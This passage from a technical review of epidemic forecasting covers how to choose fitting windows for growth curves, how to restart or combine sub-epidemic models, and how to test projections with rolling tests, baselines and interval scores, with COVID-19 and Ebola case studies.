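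Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, compared ten-day windows with windows that grew from 30 to 80 days in three US waves. They scored forecasts by a measure that penalises both wide ranges and misses, so lower is better. For forecasts ten days ahead, these were the best scores:

| Wave | Ten-day windows | Growing windows |
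|---|---|---|
| Summer 2020 | 6,355 | 5,026 |
| Winter 2020–21 | 19,189 | 20,036 |
| Summer and autumn 2021 | 37,231 | 33,506 |

The growing windows look better in two of the three waves, but the two sets of forecasts may not have covered the same days, so the ranking of methods is more informative. With ten-day windows, simple exponential smoothing, which projects a weighted average of past counts as a flat line, scored best in five of six settings. None of the three S-shaped curves, fitted alone, reached the top three in any setting. Ten noisy daily counts may not determine a slope well enough to project it, let alone the bend in an S-shaped curve.

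A narrower band is not evidence of a better window. In *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026), the bands for Texas and California narrowed as the training window grew from 90 to 150 days. The estimated pattern of public behaviour also changed with the window, and a band from a single window does not include the uncertainty from that change.

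### Restarting at a new wave

A single S-shaped curve cannot fit a window that reaches back into an earlier wave. If the analyst fits a running total, dropping the earlier wave's days is not enough, because the total still includes that wave's cases.

Suppose a second wave identical to the made-up epidemic follows an earlier wave of 10,000 cases. New cases increase the combined total by 0.2 per cent on the first day of the new wave and by 1.1 per cent on the tenth, but on a logistic or Gompertz curve this percentage can only fall. If the analyst subtracts the 10,000 earlier cases, the percentage does fall, from 22 to 21.

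*Forecasting epidemic trajectories* (Ashby, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) describes tsgc, an R package that can restart the series in this way. On a Gompertz curve, the logarithm of the total's growth rate falls along a straight line. The package lets the slope of that line, γ, change over time and updates its estimate with every count. While γ is negative, the projected total levels off. At the start of a new wave, γ can turn positive, in which case growth is faster than exponential and the projection has no peak.

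The rule for restarting is to

1. estimate γ and its standard error each day;
2. wait until γ is more than two standard errors above zero;
3. go back to the day when γ first became positive;
4. restart the running total from zero around that day, and set γ to zero so that the new wave begins with exponential growth.

The restarted model needs fewer new counts than a fit from scratch because it keeps the noise levels estimated from the earlier data and adjusts the old growth rate to the smaller total.

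Ashby and colleagues tested the method on the third COVID-19 wave in Gauteng, South Africa. For forecasts from 25 June 2021, restarting reduced the average error from 41.9 to 20.2 per cent over the next 14 days, and from 15.2 to 9.5 per cent over the next seven. This large improvement comes from one forecast date in one province. The example also restarts on 29 April, whereas the rule would restart on 21 April, when γ became positive.

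The timing would have been less clear during the wave. The researchers prefer smoothed estimates of γ, which use later counts as well as earlier ones, because estimates from earlier counts alone often trigger a restart too soon. In the Gauteng example, γ passed the two-standard-error mark on 1 May, but that estimate used data up to 25 June, which an analyst working on 1 May would not have had.

The user must choose the trigger, the type of estimate and whether to keep information from the previous wave. The user also sets how quickly γ can change by choosing the ratio of the variance of its daily drift to the variance of the noise. Ashby and colleagues recommend a ratio of 0.005, based on experience. A larger ratio makes the model follow recent counts more closely, much as a shorter window would.

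### Overlapping sub-epidemics

Waves often overlap, for example when an epidemic reaches one city while it is still spreading in another, so no single restart date separates them. Bleichrodt and colleagues instead add up several growth curves, which they call sub-epidemics. Each is a generalised logistic curve with its own growth rate, exponent p and final size. The second starts when the first one's total passes a threshold.

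The program tries many thresholds, fitting the other parameters by least squares for each, and keeps the threshold with the smallest sum of squared residuals. It then uses AICc to compare the best fits for one and two sub-epidemics.

A model with one sub-epidemic has three parameters and a model with two has seven, which is a lot for 11 weekly counts. Under the study's AICc formula, a model with two sub-epidemics ranks first in an 11-week window only if the second one cuts the sum of squared residuals by a factor of about 45. The factor is about 400 for ten weeks and 360,000 for nine. The 11-week window may therefore have done best partly because the shorter windows almost rule out a second sub-epidemic, at least for forecasts that use only the top-ranked model.

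Chowell, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *SpatialWavePredict*, use a version with at most five parameters, however many sub-epidemics there are. All of them share one growth rate and one exponent, and their sizes stay the same or shrink according to a formula. One option is

Kᵢ = K₀e^(−q(i−1))

where K₀ is the size of the first sub-epidemic and q sets how fast the sizes shrink. If K₀ is 1,000 and q is 0.5, the second and third sub-epidemics have 607 and 368 cases. The formula does not allow a later sub-epidemic to be larger than the first, so it would not suit a series like Spain's in 2020, whose second wave was several times larger than its first.

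The user chooses the type of curve, the maximum number of sub-epidemics, the formula for their sizes and how many of the best-ranked models to combine. Sub-epidemics make it easier to use a long fitting window, but the user still has to choose the window, which is 90 days in the toolbox's US COVID-19 example.

### Down-weighting old days

An analyst can also keep the older days but give them less weight. In exponentially weighted regression, each day has δ times the weight of the next day, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. *Long-term prediction intervals with many covariates* (2020) uses δ = 0.8 for a price series with a sudden drop. At that value, the weight halves about every three days back in time. In a chi-square fit, the analyst multiplies each day's contribution to chi-square by its weight.

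With δ = 0.8, a line through all 20 days of the earlier example overshoots day 34 by a factor of 1.46, compared with 2.5 for equal weights, and has a standard error of 0.141. With δ = 0.7, the overshoot falls to 1.19 and the standard error rises to 0.209. Fitting only the last ten days gives almost the same standard error with no bias, so dropping the earlier days is better here than down-weighting them.

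Down-weighting works better when growth changes gradually. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) summarises work by Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, who found that the best weights are close to exponential when a model's parameters drift in many small steps. When there is a single sudden change, the best weights take one constant value before it and another after it.

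The user has to choose δ, and a value from another field may be unsuitable. The same review suggests averaging forecasts with δ between 0.96 and 0.99, but at those values the weight takes 17 to 69 days to halve, which is far too long for an epidemic whose growth changed ten days ago. The usual chi-square formula for the standard error does not apply, because the weights no longer match the errors in the counts.

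### Choosing a length automatically or averaging

Some methods adjust the window as data arrive. Valeriano, Cintra and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential time-window learning with approximate Bayesian computation*, fitted a compartmental model to COVID-19 data from Brazil in successive windows. If the model fitted the latest window at least as well as the one before, they made the next window five days longer. Otherwise, they made it five days shorter. They kept the length between 10 and 50 days.

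The results were similar to those from fixed windows. With this method, the user doesn't have to choose a single window length, but still has to set a starting length, a step and two limits. The method also evaluates windows by how well the model fits past data, which may not show how well the model will forecast.

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) describes a different test, which rejects a long window if its estimate differs from a shorter window's by more than a threshold the user chooses. In the 20-day example, the long window gives a slope of 0.15 and the last ten days give 0.10. With errors of 10 per cent, the difference is nearly five standard errors, so a test of this kind would reject the long window. If growth had fallen only to 0.18, the difference would be about one standard error, and the test would usually keep all 20 days, with little harm.

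Instead of choosing one window, the analyst can fit the same curve to several, project each fit to the same day and average the projections. In the example, averaging the projected logarithms from the last 5, 10, 15 and 20 days gives an overshoot of 1.41 and a typical error of 0.39. That is worse than using the 10-day window alone, but better than using any of the other three alone. When growth has not changed, the average has a standard error of 0.18, about twice that of the 20-day window.

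Petersen, Haslbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing training window selection methods for prediction in non‐stationary time series*, tested averaging on mood ratings from 21 students over 28 days. They fitted a model to 24 different windows, including one that used all past data, and predicted each student's next rating. These were the mean squared errors:

| Method | Negative mood | Positive mood |
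|---|---|---|
| Last day | 1.91 | 2.78 |
| Last two days | 1.81 | 2.48 |
| All past data | 1.83 | 2.40 |
| Window with the lowest past error | 1.84 | 2.70 |
| Simple average of all 24 | 1.72 | 2.37 |

The simple average did best for negative mood and tied for best with a weighted average for positive mood. Picking the window with the lowest past error did worse than using all the data, probably because a few weeks of ratings are not enough to identify the best window reliably. An analyst who uses the rolling tests in the next section to choose a window by its past forecasts faces the same risk.

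This result may not carry over to epidemics, because it comes from mood ratings predicted only one rating ahead. When an analyst extends a growth curve by two weeks, the error from a wrong slope has much more time to grow. The analyst also has to choose which windows to average. If most of them begin before growth changed, the average will keep most of their bias.

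## Testing projections on later data

An analyst can test a method by cutting the data off at an earlier date, projecting from there, and comparing the projection with the counts that followed. *Modeling Outbreak Prediction and the Impact of Emergency Vaccination* (2025) did this once for chikungunya on the island of La Réunion. The researchers kept the 7 of 50 simulated outbreaks that came close to the 1,745 infections recorded by week 7, and their median forecast stayed within 15 per cent of the counts for weeks 8 to 13. That is a good result, but a single start date leaves a lot to luck. A rolling test repeats the comparison from many dates:

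1. take the counts as they stood on a past day, without later corrections;
2. fit the curve to them;
3. project to the chosen horizon;
4. score the projection against the counts that followed;
5. move the end date forward by a day or a week and repeat.

Analysts often skip the first step because the final series is easier to obtain. But the final series includes cases that nobody had reported by the projection date, so testing on it leaves out one of the main difficulties of projecting in real time.

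The fitting window can slide or grow. The toolbox by Chowell and colleagues keeps the window's length fixed and moves both ends forward. The studies of China, the Congo and Mexico described below keep the start fixed and move only the end forward. *StatModPredict* (2025), a program for statistical forecasts, lets the user choose the window length and several end dates at once.

### A baseline to beat

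An average error of 50 cases a day may be good or bad, depending on how hard the epidemic was to project. Comparing it with the error of a simple baseline helps show which. The usual baseline is no change, which repeats the latest daily count on every future day.

The table shows a rolling test on the noise-free, made-up logistic epidemic. For each end date, a Gompertz curve passes through the totals for day 0, the middle day and the last day, and projects new cases for the next seven days.

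| Last day of data | Average error per day, Gompertz | Average error per day, no change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 | 114 |
| 20 | 376 | 36 |
| 30 | 481 | 136 |

The Gompertz curve's projection from day 10 is about four times as accurate as the baseline, but its projection from day 20 is ten times worse than the baseline. This is because the curve keeps rising and projects 1,196 new cases for day 27, when the actual number is 443, almost the same as on day 20. An analyst who tested only from day 10 would have chosen the Gompertz curve.

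A forecast of no change is a hard baseline to beat. According to *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* (2026), only 7 of 22 models beat it when forecasting COVID-19 cases in real time between July 2020 and December 2021. A combination of the models' forecasts scored 19 per cent better than the baseline. The study's own eight models all beat it too, but the researchers ran them afterwards on finalised data and warn that this is not a strict real-time comparison.

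### Three scores

The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction. If a curve projects 100, 120 and 150 new cases and the actual counts are 110, 115 and 180, the misses are 10, 5 and 30, and the mean absolute error is 15.

Interval coverage is the share of counts that fall inside the projected range. If the 95 per cent intervals for ten days contain seven of the ten counts, coverage is 70 per cent, and the intervals are probably too narrow. Coverage alone is easy to improve by widening the intervals, since a range from zero to a million cases would nearly always contain the count.

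The interval score penalises both width and misses. For an interval from l to u that should contain a share 1 − α of the counts, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the count outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. For a 95 per cent interval, α is 0.05, so each case by which the count falls outside the interval adds 40 points. An interval of 400 to 620 scores 220 if the count is 520, and 220 + 40 × 20 = 1,020 if the count is 640.

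The weighted interval score combines several intervals with the median of the forecast, m. With n intervals and a count of y, it is

[½|y − m| + Σ(αᵢ/2) × (interval score i)] / (n + ½)

Suppose the forecast above has a median of 500 and a 50 per cent interval of 460 to 540. If the count is 640, the 50 per cent interval scores 80 + 4 × 100 = 480, and the weighted score is (70 + 0.25 × 480 + 0.025 × 1,020)/2.5 = 86.2. If the count is 520, the weighted score is (10 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.025 × 220)/2.5 = 14.2.

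If all the intervals shrink to a single number, the weighted interval score equals the absolute error. It is therefore measured in cases, and it can be used to compare a forecast that has intervals with one that does not. Both scores tend to be largest around the peak, when case counts are highest, so those days dominate an average over the whole wave. Dividing by the baseline's score for the same days makes different periods easier to compare.

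### Why running totals flatter

A projected running total consists mostly of cases that health departments have already reported. On day 21, the Gompertz curve fitted to data through day 20 is 21 per cent too high for new cases but only 2 per cent too high for the total.

Batista's logistic projections for 7 March 2020 show the same effect.

| | Projected | Reported | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, total | 6,572 | 7,134 | 8% |
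| South Korea, new cases | 259 | 367 | 30% |
| China, total | 80,588 | 80,695 | 0.1% |
| China, new cases | 39 | 44 | 11% |

Even an error of 0.1 per cent in a total can be weak evidence that a projection is good. Subtracting the new cases from the reported totals gives the previous day's totals, 6,767 for South Korea and 80,651 for China. Repeating those totals, which assumes no new cases, would have been more accurate than the curve in both countries. This comparison is harsh on the curve if Batista's data ended several days earlier. For China, 7 March was also one of the curve's more accurate days. Batista reports that errors in daily cases reached 300 per cent while errors in the totals stayed within 2 per cent.

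Scoring a projection on cumulative cases makes it look more accurate than it is, and this effect grows towards the end of a wave. On day 40 of the made-up epidemic, a projection of twice the actual number of new cases would put the total only 0.7 per cent too high. Scoring daily cases, or the increase since the last fitted count, is a fairer test.

### China in February 2020

Roosa, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time forecasts of the 2019-nCoV epidemic in China*, fitted generalised logistic, Richards and sub-epidemic curves to running totals of COVID-19 cases. Every fitting window began on 22 January, and the end date moved one day at a time from 5 February (15 daily totals) to 9 February (19). From each end date they projected 5, 10 and 15 days ahead, for Hubei province and for the rest of China. They did not report forecast errors or how often the prediction intervals contained the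 later counts, leaving that to later work, but the official counts allow a rough check.

From 9 February, the three curves projected between 34,509 and 34,596 cases in Hubei by 14 February. On that day WHO (2020) listed 36,602 laboratory-confirmed cases, so the projected totals were about 6 per cent too low. The curves projected about 7,400 to 7,500 new cases beyond the 27,100 at the end of the window, but 9,502 were reported, so the projected increase was more than 20 per cent too low. The projections differed by only 87 cases, so the spread between them did not indicate the size of the error.

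WHO also listed 15,384 cases that doctors in Hubei had diagnosed without a laboratory test, under the new counting rule. These brought the total to 51,986, about 50% more than projected. China Daily put Hubei's total at 64,786 by 24 February, while the 15-day projections ranged from 37,415 to 38,028. Most of that gap comes from the rule change, so it is of little use in judging the curves, but it matters to anyone who relied on the forecast.

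The rest of China makes a better test. For 24 February, the curves projected between 11,588 and 13,499 cases. Subtracting Hubei's cases from China Daily's national total leaves 12,872, and China Services Info's *Feb 25 daily briefing on novel coronavirus cases in China* adds 121 in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The sum, 12,993, is within the projected range. But 10,189 of those cases were already known on 9 February, so the curves projected between 1,399 and 3,310 new cases, which is a much wider range in proportion to the numbers involved.

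The same team dropped Hubei from its next forecasts because of the rule change. Roosa, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Short-term Forecasts of the COVID-19 Epidemic in Guangdong and Zhejiang, China*, fitted the three curves to daily cases up to 13 February. For Zhejiang, they projected 44 to 354 more cases by 23 February. The highest figure came from the sub-epidemic curve, which they recommended because it allowed for another small wave. By 26 February, WHO (2020) had listed 1,205 cases there, only 60 more than on 13 February, so the simpler curves were much closer. In Guangdong, the curves projected 65 to 81 more cases, and 106 had appeared by 26 February.

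### Ebola in the Congo in 2019

In *Multi-model forecasts of the ongoing Ebola epidemic*, Roosa, Tariq and colleagues (2020) ran a much fuller rolling test on the outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They made 29 weekly forecasts between 11 March and 23 September 2019, each reaching up to four weeks ahead. All the fitting windows began on 11 February, and they grew from 5 weeks to 33. For each forecast, they used the WHO report available at the time, corrected it for reporting delays and left out the latest week. They scored the forecasts against the counts reported four weeks later.

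The table below compares six curves. The endemic Richards curve lets cases settle at a steady level instead of falling to zero, and the double logistic allows two peaks. The two sub-epidemic versions differ in how quickly successive sub-epidemics shrink. Each cell gives the coverage of the 95 per cent intervals, then the mean absolute error in cases per week, for four-week forecasts.

| Curve | Rise (4 forecasts) | First fluctuating phase (10) | Second fluctuating phase (6) | Decline (9) |
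|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 69%, 38 | 38%, 37 | 0%, 63 | 8%, 28 |
| Richards | 81%, 36 | 55%, 34 | 0%, 32 | 56%, 12 |
| Endemic Richards | 81%, 19 | 65%, 51 | 88%, 9 | 17%, 36 |
| Double logistic | 100%, 66 (2 forecasts) | 55%, 56 | 88%, 9 | 81%, 13 |
| Sub-epidemic, exponential | 56%, 46 | 43%, 47 | 100%, 13 | 64%, 20 |
| Sub-epidemic, inverse | 56%, 45 | 45%, 50 | 79%, 15 | 69%, 14 |

A seventh method switched between the first four curves. It started with the logistic and moved to the next curve whenever the next curve's intervals contained more of the counts in the fitting window. It used the logistic during the rise, the Richards in the first fluctuating phase, the endemic Richards in the second and the double logistic in the decline. Its average error over all 29 forecasts was about 23 cases a week, compared with 27 for the Richards curve and 39 for the logistic. But its 95 per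 cent intervals contained only 72 per cent of the counts, and the logistic's contained 25 per cent. The assumption of Poisson errors probably contributed to this low coverage.

Curves that fitted the data closely did not reliably forecast well. For data up to 10 June, the intervals of the inverse sub-epidemic curve contained 94 per cent of the fitted counts, the most of any curve. In forecasts from the phase that ended that day, its intervals contained only 45 per cent of the counts. Longer fitting windows did not steadily reduce the uncertainty.

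Roosa and colleagues used the logistic curve as their benchmark. In the first fluctuating phase, only the Richards curve had a lower average error than the logistic, but in the second, every other curve had a much lower one. A no-change baseline would probably have been harder to beat in that second phase, when the endemic Richards curve did well by projecting a roughly steady level. The test also began after cases had surged in February, and they acknowledge that none of their methods would have predicted the surge.

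### Deaths in Mexico in 2020

In *Transmission dynamics and forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic in Mexico, March-December 2020*, Tariq, Banda and colleagues (2021) forecast daily deaths instead of cases. They fitted generalised logistic, Richards and sub-epidemic curves to windows that began on 20 March and grew from 107 to 193 days. They projected 30 days ahead from each of 13 data sets, for the whole country and for Mexico City.

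The sub-epidemic curve had the lowest mean absolute error in 10 of the 13 forecasts for Mexico and 10 of the 13 for Mexico City. It also had the best coverage in nine of the national forecasts. The other two curves projected a continuing decline every time, but deaths levelled off in the autumn. In three of the Mexico City forecasts, all made between the end of August and late September, the 95 per cent intervals of all three curves contained none of the 30 daily values.

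The forecasts look more accurate when their errors are measured against cumulative deaths rather than new deaths. The Richards curve projected 57,186 cumulative deaths by 1 September, 15 per cent below the eventual figure of 67,075. But only about 17,000 people died during the 30 days of the forecast, so the shortfall of 9,889 was well over half of the deaths in that period. The 95 per cent interval, 48,270 to 67,114, just contained the outcome because its width exceeded the whole month's deaths.

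The thirteen forecasts also provide less evidence than thirteen independent tests would, because they overlap. Together they cover 115 days, which is less than four separate 30-day periods, and the last two cover exactly the same days. One unexpected change in the death rate therefore affects several scores.

Tariq and colleagues used smoothed estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a US research centre, both to fit the curves and to score the forecasts, so the test leaves out much of the scatter in real daily reports. They also compared the curves with IHME's own forecasts, which had an advantage because they were scored against IHME's later estimates.

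### Seven curves for Italy

After their first projection for Italy failed, Ciufolini and Paolozzi stopped fitting running totals and fitted the number of new cases per swab instead, to allow for the growth in testing. They compared seven curves, including one based on Max Planck's formula for thermal radiation:

At² / (Be^(Ct) − 1)

Here t is the number of days since the start of the data, and A, B and C are fitted parameters. This curve rises quickly and falls slowly, as the Italian ratio did.

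They fitted each curve three times, to data from 25 February 2020 up to 2 May, 18 April and 4 April, and compared each fit with the ratios up to 16 May. For each test they report two numbers, labelled the mean and the root-mean-square (RMS) of the residuals. Several RMS values are smaller than the absolute value of the corresponding mean, which is impossible for a true RMS. For the Planck curve fitted up to 2 May, for example, the mean is −0.0044 and the "RMS" is 0.0034. The second number must be the spread around the mean, so the overall error is √(mean² + spread²). The table gives this error in cases per 1,000 swabs.

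| Curve | Last 2 weeks | Last 4 weeks | Last 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck, 3 parameters | 5.6 | 6.7 | 12.0 |
| Gamma | 4.5 | 5.9 | 12.5 |
| Beta | 3.1 | 7.3 | 17.9 |
| Lognormal | 13.8 | 19.0 | 42.5 |
| Planck, 2 parameters | 15.2 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| Gaussian | 19.7 | 27.6 | 35.5 |
| Weibull | 95.2 | 112.3 | 143.6 |

The best curve is different in each column. The table supports Ciufolini and Paolozzi's choice of the Planck, beta and gamma curves as the best three, but the evidence for putting the Planck curve first is weak, because it is best only over six weeks, and by a small margin. The errors are also large enough to matter. Up to 4 May the ratio had never been below 21.6 cases per 1,000 swabs, so an error of 5.6 is about a quarter of that level.

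The three test periods all end on 16 May, so the days from 2 May count in all three columns, and a curve that happened to suit early May would do well in every test. The researchers also chose the best curves using the same data they scored them on. With seven curves to choose from, the best curve's error is probably somewhat lower than it would be on new data. A fairer test would have chosen a curve using, for example, the ratios up to 2 May, and scored only that curve on the following two weeks.

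The date they projected for the ratio to fall to a fifth of its earlier minimum depended on the curve. It was 27 May with the Planck curve, 30 May with the gamma and 3 May with the Gaussian. A simulation with 25,000 runs and errors of 20 per cent gave the Planck date a standard deviation of only 2.3 days.

Ciufolini and Paolozzi, in *Analysis of the prediction of the 2021 time-evolution of the Covid-19 pandemic*, fitted the Planck curve to Italian data from July and August 2021 and reported that it predicted the following weeks well. This is better evidence for the curve because they had singled it out the year before, but it covers only one more wave.

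### Choosing a window by its past forecasts

The same problem arises when an analyst uses a rolling test to choose the fitting window, as in the mpox study that settled on 11 weeks. To avoid it, the analyst has to keep some counts out of the choice. Suppose there are 60 days of counts, the horizon is 14 days, and the candidate windows are the last 10, 15 and 20 days. The steps are then to

1. write down the curve, the candidate windows, the horizon and the score before testing anything;
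2. set aside days 47 to 60 for the final test;
3. make forecasts with each window from every day between day 20 and day 32, so that the last forecast ends on day 46;
4. divide each window's average score by the baseline's for the same days, and choose the window with the lowest result;
5. use that window to forecast days 47 to 60 from day 46, once, and report the score whatever it is;
6. refit the curve to the latest counts with the same window length and make the real projection.

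If the score in step 5 is poor and the analyst tries another window, the counts from days 47 to 60 have influenced the choice of window, so only new counts can provide a fair test.

*Forecasting continued increase in primary and secondary syphilis in the United States* (2026) combines a rolling test with separate held-out data in this way. However, a new outbreak lacks the years of surveillance data available for syphilis. In the 60-day example, the 13 forecasts in step 3 cover only days 21 to 46, less than two horizons. A small difference between windows is therefore probably noise, and averaging their projections may be safer than choosing the window that tested best.

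Other outbreaks can supply more evidence. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* adds 160 simulated outbreaks to its five cities, on the grounds that single epidemics are too few to rank forecasting methods reliably. It scores each forecast on the cases 22 to 28 days after the last count used in that forecast. Simulations can also help choose a fitting window, provided that growth changes in them about as often and as sharply as in real epidemics.

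An analyst who can't hold back two weeks of data can instead choose the window again at each date, using only forecasts whose outcomes are already known. With a 14-day horizon, a choice made on day 40 can use forecasts made up to day 26. Every new forecast is then a fair test of the whole procedure, because the counts it predicts arrive after the choice. The drawback is that the choice relies on forecasts at least 14 days old. In the Congo, the endemic Richards curve had the lowest average error in the second fluctuating phase, so a rule of this kind could easily have selected it at the end of July 2019. In the decline that followed, it had the highest error of all six curves.
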